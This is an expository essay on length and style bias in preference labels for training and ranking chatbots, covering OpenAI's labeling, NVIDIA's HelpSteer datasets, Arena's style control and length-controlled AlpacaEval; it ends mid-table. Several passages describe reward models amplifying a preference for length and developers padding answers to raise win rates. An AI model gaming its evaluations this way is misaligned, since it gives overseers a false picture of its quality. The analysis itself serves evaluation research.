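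When researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95 percent. They may have corrected real mistakes, or they may have deferred to each other, as Linacre suspected of essay raters.

Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison. Dropping the labelers with poorer agreement didn't make the reward model more accurate. A reward model learns from tens of thousands of comparisons, so individual labelers' mistakes largely cancel out, though a preference for length that labelers share does not. A testing program has to be stricter about individual raters' mistakes, because each student needs an accurate score.

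### Conciseness comes fifth

The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Labelers were to give more weight to the qualities near the top of the list. The instructions defined a concise summary as "short and to-the-point", but a labeler who chose a longer summary because it captured more of the post was still following them.

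OpenAI gave labelers one worked example of a comparison and told them they would pick up the trade-offs "through practice and feedback". So they would learn how much extra length the researchers thought an extra detail was worth. As with essay calibration, this training can only be as good as the researchers' judgment.

Judging roughly from figures published by Stiennon and colleagues, the labelers don't seem to have liked length more than the researchers did. For pairs of summaries from the same small model, always picking the longer one would have matched the labelers' choice 54.4 percent of the time and the researchers' choice 55.5 percent, though the researchers' figure has a standard error of about 4 points. It is unclear how much of this slight preference arose because the longer summaries were better.

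In a separate task, labelers scored single summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The instructions for this task came much closer to providing anchor papers. They defined scores of 1, 4 and 7 and included several Reddit summaries with the researchers' scores and explanations.

None of the four scales measured conciseness. To score 7 for coverage, a summary had to include all the important information, which is easier in a longer summary. Models with high coverage scores also tended to have high overall scores. OpenAI used these scores to evaluate its models and trained the reward model on the comparisons.

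### A limit of 48 tokens

To reduce the influence of length, OpenAI kept only posts whose original summaries had 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 18 to 36 words. The models also had to keep their summaries under 48 tokens.

Labelers preferred longer summaries within the permitted range, so the models trained on human feedback learned to write close to the limit. The models' summaries were longer on average than the ones Reddit users had written. A student facing a word limit has the same incentive to use the whole allowance, but training on a reward model pushes every summary toward the limit.

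Stiennon and colleagues then adjusted the results statistically. They fitted a model of this form to the labelers' choices:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a₁ − a₂ + λ ln(L₁ / L₂)

P is the probability that a labeler prefers the first summary. a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of the systems that wrote the two summaries, L₁ and L₂ are their lengths in the same order, and λ measures how strongly choices depend on relative length. Setting the lengths equal makes the last term zero and leaves only the difference in strength.

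Suppose a₁ − a₂ is 0.6 and λ is 1. If the first summary has 45 tokens and the second has 30, the log odds are 0.6 + ln(45/30), or about 1.0, and labelers prefer the first summary 73 percent of the time. They prefer it 65 percent of the time if the two are equally long.

In the real data, adjusting for length lowered the preference for the larger model's summaries over the human-written ones by about 5 percentage points, to about 65 percent. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over a same-size model trained without human feedback.

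The adjusted figure isn't necessarily fairer, because λ, like the trend in SAT scores, includes both undeserved credit for length and deserved credit for what the extra words contain. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' labelers gave the first three sentences of news articles an average of 6.23 out of 7, and the official summaries, which were about a third shorter, 5.54. Adjusting for length reduced the first figure to 5.68, removing four-fifths of the gap.

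The researchers checked 20 cases in which labelers had preferred the opening sentences by at least three points. In 13 of them, the official summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. So although the preference looks like a strong length bias, the labelers had good reasons for many of these choices, and a length adjustment would discount some of them.

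A different test gives better evidence of bias in the reward model. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other labelers and the reward model then chose between the original and edited versions.

| Who chose | Preferred the edit when it made the summary longer | Preferred the edit when it made the summary shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers | 88.6% | 76.2% |
| Larger reward model | 89.2% | 66.0% |

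(The paper's main text gives a slightly lower figure, 62.6 percent, for the reward model and shorter edits.) The labelers' gap of 12 points could be a bias, or the additions may have been more useful than the cuts. The reward model's gap is 23 points, nearly twice as large, so it amplified whatever preference for length it had learned from the labelers, even with the length limit and close supervision of the labelers.

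### Screening labelers for InstructGPT

Judging chatbot answers is a broader task, since users may ask for anything from a story to a list of career ideas. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors with a four-part screening:

1. Candidates flagged sensitive content, and the researchers measured how often they agreed with the flags.
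2. They ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. They wrote answers to sensitive requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
4. They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The guideline was 75 percent agreement on the first two parts and an average of 6 on the third, but the final choice was subjective. The screening resembles the qualifying test for essay raters. The right cutoff depends heavily on the task. Researchers agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time on summaries, so a candidate whose judgment was as good as a researcher's could easily miss a 75 percent cutoff on that task.

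The screening didn't obviously make labelers more consistent. Those who passed it agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, while unscreened labelers hired from the same companies agreed 77.3 percent of the time. The unscreened group may have had easier comparisons, or OpenAI's search for people sensitive to different groups' preferences may have brought in more varied opinions. As with essay raters, higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.

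Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6 percent of those made by labelers in the remaining group. The labelers therefore had much in common, which could reflect either shared good judgment or shared bias.

### The warning about rambling

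OpenAI asked labelers to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. It published an excerpt from its instructions for the final evaluation, which lists "Not giving overly long or rambling answers, or repeating information from the question" under helpfulness. The excerpt also lists clear language, but it doesn't mention formatting, such as headings or bullet points.

This warning about length lets the labeler decide what counts as "overly long", much as an essay rubric lets the rater decide what counts as "thorough". A labeler who likes detailed answers can agree with the warning and still choose the longer answer every time. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, instead deducts a fixed amount for every character beyond 2,000, according to *MDIA* (2026).

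While collecting training data, OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, it told them to usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first, although a much more helpful answer could win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low. In borderline cases, it told them to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

A change like this alters what the labels measure. The reward model was trained on labels from people who put helpfulness first, but labelers then judged the finished chatbot by a different standard. An essay-scoring program that changed its rubric weights between training and live scoring would have trouble explaining its scores.

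Labelers also answered yes-or-no questions about each answer. The only one that could involve length was whether the answer met any explicit constraint in the request. If a user asked for two paragraphs at most, length became part of the construct, and a labeler could record a violation directly.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. The warning may have made such answers less common, but they didn't compare labelers who had seen it with labelers who hadn't. The closest evidence comes from Jansen and colleagues, who tested a spelling warning on trainee teachers.

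### Why a comparison has no anchor paper

An anchor paper can illustrate a score of 4 because a 4 means roughly the same thing for every essay on the task. No single answer can illustrate "better" in a preference label, because labelers may prefer the same answer to a poor one but not to an excellent one.

Example comparisons can still teach labelers how to trade one quality against another. In terms of the score equation, a labeler chooses the first of two answers if this difference is positive:

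difference = (q₁ − q₂) + (B + b)(s₁ − s₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

Suppose a 200-word answer has a quality of 4 and a 400-word answer has a quality of 3.5. A labeler who adds 0.4 points per hundred words gives the longer answer 0.8 extra points and chooses it, while a labeler who ignores length chooses the shorter one. If researchers used this pair as an example and explained why the shorter answer is better, the first labeler would learn that length alone doesn't make an answer better.

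If the longer answer's quality were only 2, both labelers would choose the shorter one, and neither would learn anything about length from the example. The useful examples are close comparisons, which are also the ones where researchers are most likely to disagree. The researchers would need to discuss each one first, as a range-finding committee does. The set should also include pairs in which the longer answer is better, or labelers might learn to prefer short answers.

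The variety of requests also makes it hard to provide anchors for chatbot answers. New York supplied ten anchors for a single essay task, whereas the training data for InstructGPT's reward model covered about 33,000 requests. The right length for a cooking tip may be wrong for a legal question. Examples could cover common types of request, but labelers would have to rely on their own judgment for most requests.

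There is also less agreement about who the experts are. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment, but warned that researchers' labels probably shouldn't be the gold standard for more complex tasks where people disagree about good behavior. InstructGPT's labelers had to guess what the users who wrote the requests wanted. A sincere liking for long answers is part of the construct if the construct is whatever people prefer, but it can be a bias if the construct is how well an answer solves the user's problem.

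### Instructions since InstructGPT

Later projects often ask labelers for their personal preference. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) borrowed partly from OpenAI's guidelines but defined a helpful answer as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Labelers marked their preference on a scale from 1 to 8. The instructions warned them about incomplete answers and answers that only promise to do the task, but not about length, and included no scored examples.

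The large chatbot companies don't appear to publish the instructions their labelers follow now, so outsiders can't tell whether these include scored examples or warnings about length. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes such instructions as intricate documents that a developer and a data company agree on, and gives InstructGPT's as a popular example. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

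*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset for which 3,603 people in five countries compared answers according to their own opinions instead of an external rubric. Training them to match researchers' judgments would have defeated the purpose, so any widespread preference for longer answers would stay in the data.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a calibration step meant to give its 16 annotators a common understanding of four criteria without imposing one correct taste. The annotators then had to choose one of two research reports and write a short reason. The researchers set no weights for the criteria because they wanted to learn how people trade them off. The reports kept their formatting, so annotators could see headings and lists as well as content.

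*Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, still uses fixed score points. Annotators first score each answer against written criteria, then directly compare answers with equal scores and check the final ranking against the original scores. Anchors could be added to show what each score means, but this method takes more work per answer. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also combines separate ratings with a ranking, and its annotators flag any request that needs an answer of more than 2,000 words.

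*Modeling human preference*, an undated post by the data-labeling company Toloka, describes guidelines that define each criterion in detail, followed by five training tasks. Annotators had trouble judging naturalness because chatbots now write so much like people, so Toloka told them to look out for "AI-sounding" phrases such as "Certainly! Here's…". This makes the criterion easier to apply, but an annotator could mark down a good answer for its opening words.

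*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a person, asked labelers for an overall preference without suggesting that a more personalized answer was better. Its instructions could easily be adapted to tell labelers that a longer answer is not better just because it is longer.

Ten participants in the same study repeated their comparisons three days later and favored the same answer in only 68 percent of the 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were especially inconsistent, so the researchers used only strong preferences to test reward models. This makes the test more reliable, but it excludes close comparisons, where a small reward for length is most likely to decide which answer wins.

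## NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets and separate ratings for each quality

A preference label shows which answer a person chose but, like a holistic essay score, it doesn't show whether accuracy or length influenced the judgment. The chip company NVIDIA has tried to fix this with HelpSteer, a series of public datasets in which people rate several qualities of each answer separately. One reason for the project was a worry, raised by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) in *HelpSteer*, that models trained only on preferences could learn to favor long answers even when they were unhelpful.

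### Five ratings for each answer

The first dataset had one annotator per answer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a more careful second round, in which about 1,000 people in the United States rated 21,362 answers, two for each request, on five scales from 0 to 4. The table paraphrases the two ends of each scale.

| Attribute | Rating of 0 | Rating of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Does exactly what the user wanted |
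| Correctness | Completely wrong | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | A child could understand it | An expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | As short as it can be | Particularly long, wordy or detailed |

Annotators judged verbosity against what the user would expect, so two answers of the same length could get different ratings. A long answer got a 4 whether its length came from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". The verbosity rating therefore measures the amount of text, while the other ratings measure its value.

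Because each rating has a fixed meaning, the guidelines could include rated examples similar to anchor papers. In one example, the request asks whether a paragraph about a song contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3 and 2. In another example, a long list of eczema treatments gets 3 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity, while a short answer that blames the patient's soul gets 1 for both. Together, the examples show that neither long nor short answers are always better.

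### Extra raters and discarded answers

At least three people rated each HelpSteer2 answer. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. An average of 3.41 people rated each answer, which suggests that about a fifth of the answers went to five. The researchers then kept the three ratings that agreed best. If those still differed by more than two points on helpfulness, they dropped both answers to the request, which removed about 10 percent of the data. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, also removed ratings by people who often disagreed with others. The final dataset leaves out about half of all the ratings.

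Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Attribute | First ratings | After improvements | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
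| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The improvements included clearer instructions for unusual cases, but also the removal of ratings that disagreed with the others, so it's hard to tell how much the annotators improved. Keeping only the ratings that agree automatically raises agreement. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, and keeping only those three would give perfect agreement even though every choice was random. The effect in HelpSteer2 must be much smaller, since most answers had only three ratings originally.

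Agreement on verbosity remained modest even though length is easy to measure, probably because people differ in how long an answer they expect. The last filtering step barely changed this agreement because it was based only on helpfulness.

Adding two more annotators is like sending a disputed essay to a third reader, except that a dataset can leave out difficult cases, while a testing program has to score every student. Suppose the first three people rate a long answer 4, 4 and 1 for helpfulness, and two more rate it 3 and 1. The three closest ratings are 4, 4 and 3, which average 3.7, while all five average 2.6. If the two people who gave it a 1 had noticed a serious mistake, or were the only two who weren't impressed by its length, the dataset would now contain a wrong rating that looks reliable. In the score equation, this procedure removes unusual values of b but leaves B unchanged.

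Discarding disputed answers also removes cases where people reasonably want different things. Wang and colleagues allowed ratings to differ by up to two points partly for this reason. A reward model trained on the remaining answers still learns less about such cases, and the final agreement figures make the task look easier than it was.

### Did the verbosity scale keep length out of helpfulness?

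The correlations with helpfulness changed considerably between the first two datasets.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | .85 | .94 |
| Coherence | .63 | .50 |
| Complexity | .24 | .18 |
| Verbosity | .26 | .06 |
| Length in characters | .20 | .08 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the lower figures for complexity and verbosity as a sign that these qualities influenced annotators less. That's possible, but the new answers also came from stronger models and were three times as long, at about 1,500 characters instead of 500. As with essays, extra words probably improve a very short answer more than a long one, so the credit that length deserved could have fallen without any change in B.

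A correlation over a whole dataset can also hide a preference for length. Suppose an easy question gets a 100-word answer rated 3 and a 200-word answer rated 4, and a hard question gets a 400-word answer rated 1 and a 500-word answer rated 2. The longer answer to each question gets the higher rating, but the correlation between length and rating across all four answers is −.71. The comparison between answers to the same question is what matters for training a chatbot.

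Neither dataset shows whether rating verbosity separately kept length from affecting the helpfulness ratings. To find out, researchers would need to have one group rate only helpfulness and another rate all five qualities, with padding added to some of the answers. The essay experiments give some reason for doubt, since spelling errors lowered the other scores even when spelling was scored separately.

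Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model trained to explicitly predict verbosity can learn to separate it from quality. But if raters gave longer responses undeserved credit for helpfulness, the model will still learn that bias. The verbosity score is useful mainly because a developer can subtract it afterwards.

### Weighting the ratings

A reward model that predicts five ratings needs a way to combine them into one reward. For one of their models, Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the best results on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. This table applies their weights to two invented answers.

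| Attribute | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 3 | 4 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 3 | 3 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 2 | 2 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 1 | 3 |
| **Reward with all five** | | **6.85** | **6.70** |
| **Reward with the first three** | | **6.15** | **6.80** |

The short answer scores slightly higher with all five weights, because the long answer gains 0.65 for its extra point of helpfulness but loses 0.80 for its two extra points of verbosity. If only the first three weights are used, the long answer scores much higher. Wang and colleagues used those three when they trained chatbots with direct preference optimization and proximal policy optimization, so they did not penalize verbosity in that training.

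As with the length adjustment for OpenAI's summaries, the penalty corrects a bias only if the long answer didn't deserve its extra point. A search for the best benchmark score doesn't show whether the answer deserved it, because the search never estimates B. The search also gave complexity a positive weight, so an answer can earn a higher reward for sophisticated vocabulary.

Separate ratings at least let developers change how much each quality counts later. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) used the HelpSteer2 ratings to define many preference targets and tested how well models could adapt to each. One user's target could favor brief answers and another's detailed ones.

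### The move to direct preferences

NVIDIA soon added direct comparisons between answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), to compare reward models trained on ratings with ones trained on preferences for the same answers. Converting the existing ratings into preferences had worked poorly in early experiments, partly because two answers can both deserve a 3 while one is slightly better. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 percent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

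Three to five people compared each pair of answers. They rated one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other and explained why in writing, which made the labels easier to interpret. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers.

Agreement on the raw preferences was 0.49. It rose to 0.84 after the researchers kept the three most similar judgments and dropped pairs with large disagreements, about 10 percent of the total. It reached 0.88 after they also dropped pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, another 22 percent. Those pairs include many of the close comparisons in which length matters most.

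A reward model trained on all five ratings scored 92.4 on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0 of one trained only on helpfulness. Training on helpfulness first and preferences second raised the score to 93.7, so the two kinds of judgment seem to contain different information. None of these scores measures how much the models rely on length.

The new guidelines were stricter about length, requiring annotators to penalize unnecessary verbosity and choose the shorter answer if two were otherwise tied. They also gave more credit for formatting, which ranked above clarity. In one example, a longer answer about photosynthesis wins because of its style, formatting and additional facts. Formatting had therefore become part of what the ratings were meant to measure, as spelling is in the Regents rubric.

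### Longer answers still won

The 2025 dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, has more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators. They still rated the five qualities, now from 1 to 5, before choosing an answer. Under the guidelines, verbosity should usually not affect the choice directly. Annotators were to count irrelevant detail against coherence and missing information against correctness, and to choose the shorter answer in a tie.

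Preferred answers were nevertheless longer on average, by 9 percent for general requests, 11 percent for science and technology, 19 percent for code and 4 percent for languages other than English. About 31 percent of the written reasons contained a word such as "concise", "detailed" or "thorough". Some of this was legitimate, since the coding guidelines, for instance, asked for enough comments in the code.

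Another part of the project suggests that general answers could be improved without becoming much longer. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected written feedback because a low rating for correctness doesn't show where the mistake is. Other annotators then used the feedback to improve some of the answers. General answers averaged about 1,700 characters, and editing added only 34. Science and technology answers became slightly shorter, while code answers grew by about a third. This isn't a clean test of bias, because the researchers left out the best and worst answers and editors may avoid the work of adding material.

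The RM-Bench benchmark tests the reward models more directly because it varies an answer's length without changing whether it is correct. NVIDIA's English reward model preferred a short correct answer to a short incorrect one 84.6 percent of the time, but this fell to 59.8 percent when the incorrect answer was long. The model trained on the other languages fell only from 84.7 to 78.3 percent. That fits the smaller difference in length in its training data, though the two models' data also came from different annotators judging different requests.

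The researchers then used each reward model to train a chatbot. With the English reward model, the chatbot's average answer on one set of test questions grew from 1,828 characters to 6,920. When asked for a folk tune in a simple text notation, this chatbot also explained the notation, recommended software and gave tips on composing. *HelpSteer3-Preference* attributes the growth to the preference for longer answers in the training data, but defends the extra material as useful to beginners and easy to skip. Training with the multilingual reward model left answer length about the same.

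A difference of 9 to 19 percent in the labels became an almost fourfold increase in the chatbot's answers, despite separate ratings, written reasons and an instruction to prefer the shorter answer in a tie.

### Criteria written for each request

Another approach is to have experts list what a good answer to each request should contain, as OpenAI's HealthBench does for medical questions. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and rubrics by 262 physicians who have practiced across 60 countries. The survey discusses the results in terms of reliability and cost, not length.

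Itemized criteria should make padding less effective. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking the baby's age and 2 for explaining how to take a temperature. A 60-word answer that covers the first two gets 8 points. A 200-word answer that repeats the same advice also gets 8, whereas an annotator giving a general helpfulness rating might rate the longer answer higher.

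But a 200-word answer that also explains how to take a temperature gets 10, so a chatbot can raise its score by including everything a physician might have put on the list. Unless some criteria subtract points for irrelevant material, wrong guesses don't lower the score. HealthBench Professional discourages long answers by penalizing those over 2,000 characters.

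## Statistical corrections for length and style in chatbot comparisons

NVIDIA's annotators still preferred longer answers after being told to choose the shorter one in a tie. Another approach is to let people choose freely and subtract the effect of length afterwards, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a request, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, run by a group called LMSYS, and later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena.

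### Style control

Arena ranks chatbots with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four properties of the answers to this model: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The result, called style control, has the same form as the length adjustment for OpenAI's summaries:

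ln(P / (1 − P)) = a₁ − a₂ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

P is the probability that the first answer wins, and a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of the two chatbots. Each z is the difference between the answers on one feature, and each γ measures how strongly votes depend on that feature. To calculate z for length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum, then normalizes the result so that the four coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens count for far more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520.

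A logistic regression on all the votes estimates the strengths and the coefficients together. The style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths, so it in effect predicts which chatbot would win if the two answers had the same length and formatting.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
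| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length matters far more than formatting. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists more than triples, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Leaving out formatting barely changes the coefficient for length.

Suppose the first chatbot is slightly weaker than the second (a₁ − a₂ = −0.20) but writes 600 tokens with nine lists, while the second writes 200 tokens with three. Neither uses headers or bold. For both token count and list count, the difference divided by the sum is 0.5. If normalizing means dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25, both z values are 2.

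| Term | Log odds |
|---|---|
| Difference in strength | −0.20 |
| Length (0.249 × 2) | +0.50 |
| Lists (0.031 × 2) | +0.06 |
| Total | +0.36 |

The weaker chatbot wins 59 percent of such votes. With equal length and formatting, it would win 45 percent.

### How far the rankings moved

Style control changed the 2024 leaderboard considerably. The table shows two models from Anthropic, one from OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini) and one from xAI (Grok-2-mini). Models with overlapping margins of error can share a rank.

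| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Before style control, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, tied with the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which puzzled people who used all three. Controlling for style broke the tie. OpenAI's top model stayed in first place in every version of the ranking.

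Claude 3 Opus could rank 14th, 8th or 10th, depending on which features the analyst controls for. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. A user who finds lists easier to read may reasonably want them to count in a model's favor.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for emojis and tone to the regression. The length coefficient was 0.238, almost the same as before, and emojis had practically no effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64 percent of votes, but the coefficients for tone were small once the regression included length and formatting. The extra controls lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7.

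LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time. LMArena has since published its leaderboard code, which still uses the Bradley-Terry model with optional extra features. Anyone can therefore repeat the calculation on the votes LMArena releases.

The correction doesn't apply equally well to every kind of request. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena returned its leaderboard for web-searching chatbots to the plain Bradley-Terry model by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier answers, so Arena added a regression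 term for each bias.

Scale AI, which supplied NVIDIA's annotators, runs a similar leaderboard based on comparisons made in its own chat application. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. Controlling for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th.

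### When a language model is the judge

AlpacaEval was a popular automated benchmark in 2024. GPT-4 Turbo compared a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline, and the model's score was the percentage of comparisons it won. Developers could raise this score just by making their models write longer answers.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Their regression has three parts:

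ln(P / (1 − P)) = model + φ · tanh(d) + instruction

The first term is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline, and the last allows for some requests being harder for the baseline than others. The difference in length, d, is measured in standard deviations. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less, with a value of 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the middle term to zero and recalculated the win rate. Chatbot Arena uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate φ for each.

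They tested whether the new score was harder to manipulate by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible.

| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |

Across the models tested, the relative spread between the three versions fell from 25 to 10 percent. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

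The higher correlation is good evidence that the new score is closer to what people prefer, but weaker evidence that it is free of length bias, because Arena had not yet introduced style control and its voters also favored longer answers. The correlation probably rose because GPT-4 Turbo had favored length more than the voters did, or because developers had exploited its preference in ways that wouldn't work as well on people. Dubois and colleagues found that the scores of open models trained on human or automated preferences fell the most after the correction, which fits the second explanation.

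### Does the correction remove real quality?

As with OpenAI's summaries, the length coefficient combines B, the undeserved reward for length, with the reward for real improvements that extra words can bring, such as adding a missing step to an explanation.

Suppose one chatbot's answers are typically one normalized unit longer than another's, and it wins 57 percent of their comparisons (log odds of 0.30). With a length coefficient of 0.25, the correction lowers the log odds to 0.05, a win rate of 51 percent. The same votes are consistent with different correct win rates, depending on how much of the coefficient is bias: 51 percent if all of it is bias, 54 percent if half of it reflects better answers, and 57 percent if all of it does.

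Chatbot comparisons have one advantage over scoring students who have written only one essay each, because every chatbot writes thousands of answers of different lengths. The regression can therefore estimate the length coefficient mostly by comparing each chatbot's longer answers with its shorter ones, rather than by comparing wordy chatbots with terse ones.

But a chatbot's shorter answers may also be worse for other reasons. Some are refusals or misunderstand the request, and would lose at any length. Some of its longer answers work through a problem step by step, which LMSYS notes could increase both length and quality. In both cases, the regression attributes a difference in quality to length, so the correction subtracts too much from the scores of chatbots that usually write long answers.

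Dubois and colleagues attacked their own length correction by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters. They left intact only the answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The shortened answers lost, and the uncorrected win rate was 3.7 percent. A simple version of the correction attributed these losses to length and raised the win rate to 25.9 percent. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients lowered it to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the uncorrected rate, even though most of the answers were useless.

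Waiting time raises the same problem on Scale AI's leaderboard. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th with extended thinking, and from 2nd to 4th without it. But among Claude models, thinking helped on harder requests, so the correction probably removed some credit for better answers. Scale AI acknowledges that its regression may leave out other causes of these preferences.

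In 2026, Arena added one term for whether an answer appears on the left or right and another for the advantage of models from the same company. An answer isn't better because it is on the left, so if Arena assigns the sides at random, the position term measures only bias. It is less clear whether the same-company advantage is bias. Arena's 2025 data showed that Gemini models did better in later turns when the previous answer also came from a Gemini model. Users may have wanted more of a style they already liked, but the models may also have written better follow-ups to answers from their own family.

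### The case for correcting anyway

Defenders of these corrections acknowledge the problem. LMSYS called style control a first step and described its analysis as observational. It mainly argues that publishing rankings with and without the correction lets people see how much a chatbot's position depends on style. Dubois and colleagues argue, more practically, that a score is a poor measure of a model if one sentence of instructions changes it from 23 to 64 percent, and that the corrected score is more stable and closer to human rankings.

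The practical case for correcting for length and style is convincing for a leaderboard that developers are trying to climb. Padding is an easy way to gain votes in the plain ranking, and the correction makes it worth much less, even if it is sometimes unfair to a chatbot whose long answers are good. The case is less convincing for someone choosing a chatbot, because the extra explanation in long answers is part of what that person will get.

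A padding experiment like the one proposed for the SAT could show how much of the coefficient is bias. Arena could pad a random half of one chatbot's answers and compare how often the two halves win. LMSYS said in 2024 that it was looking forward to running randomized trials on length and formatting, but Arena doesn't appear to have published one.

The AlpacaEval test varied length deliberately, but the content changed too. A model asked for as much detail as possible will add some useful facts along with the padding. The drop from 50 to 42 percent for GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers could therefore be leftover length bias or a fair penalty for what the model left out. RM-Bench controls for correctness, but it tests reward models, not the people who vote.

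### Rater models for people and for model judges

Style control estimates how much a feature of the answer affects votes on average across voters, whereas the many-facet Rasch model estimates how raters differ from one another. A basic Rasch correction for rater severity would have no effect on Arena's votes, because severity cancels out when a voter chooses between two answers.

Voters may still differ in how much they like long answers. A regression could give each voter a separate length coefficient, but this would take many votes per person, and about 60 percent of Scale AI's participants made three comparisons or fewer. Arena uses a simpler method. Since September 2025, it has removed votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous, much as a testing program might use fit statistics to find erratic raters. This might catch a voter who always prefers the longer answer,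 but it would not catch a mild preference that most voters share.

Severity matters again when raters give scores instead of choosing, and recent work has applied the Rasch model to language models that do this. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each. Four of the 12 show the pattern:

| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
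|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 |
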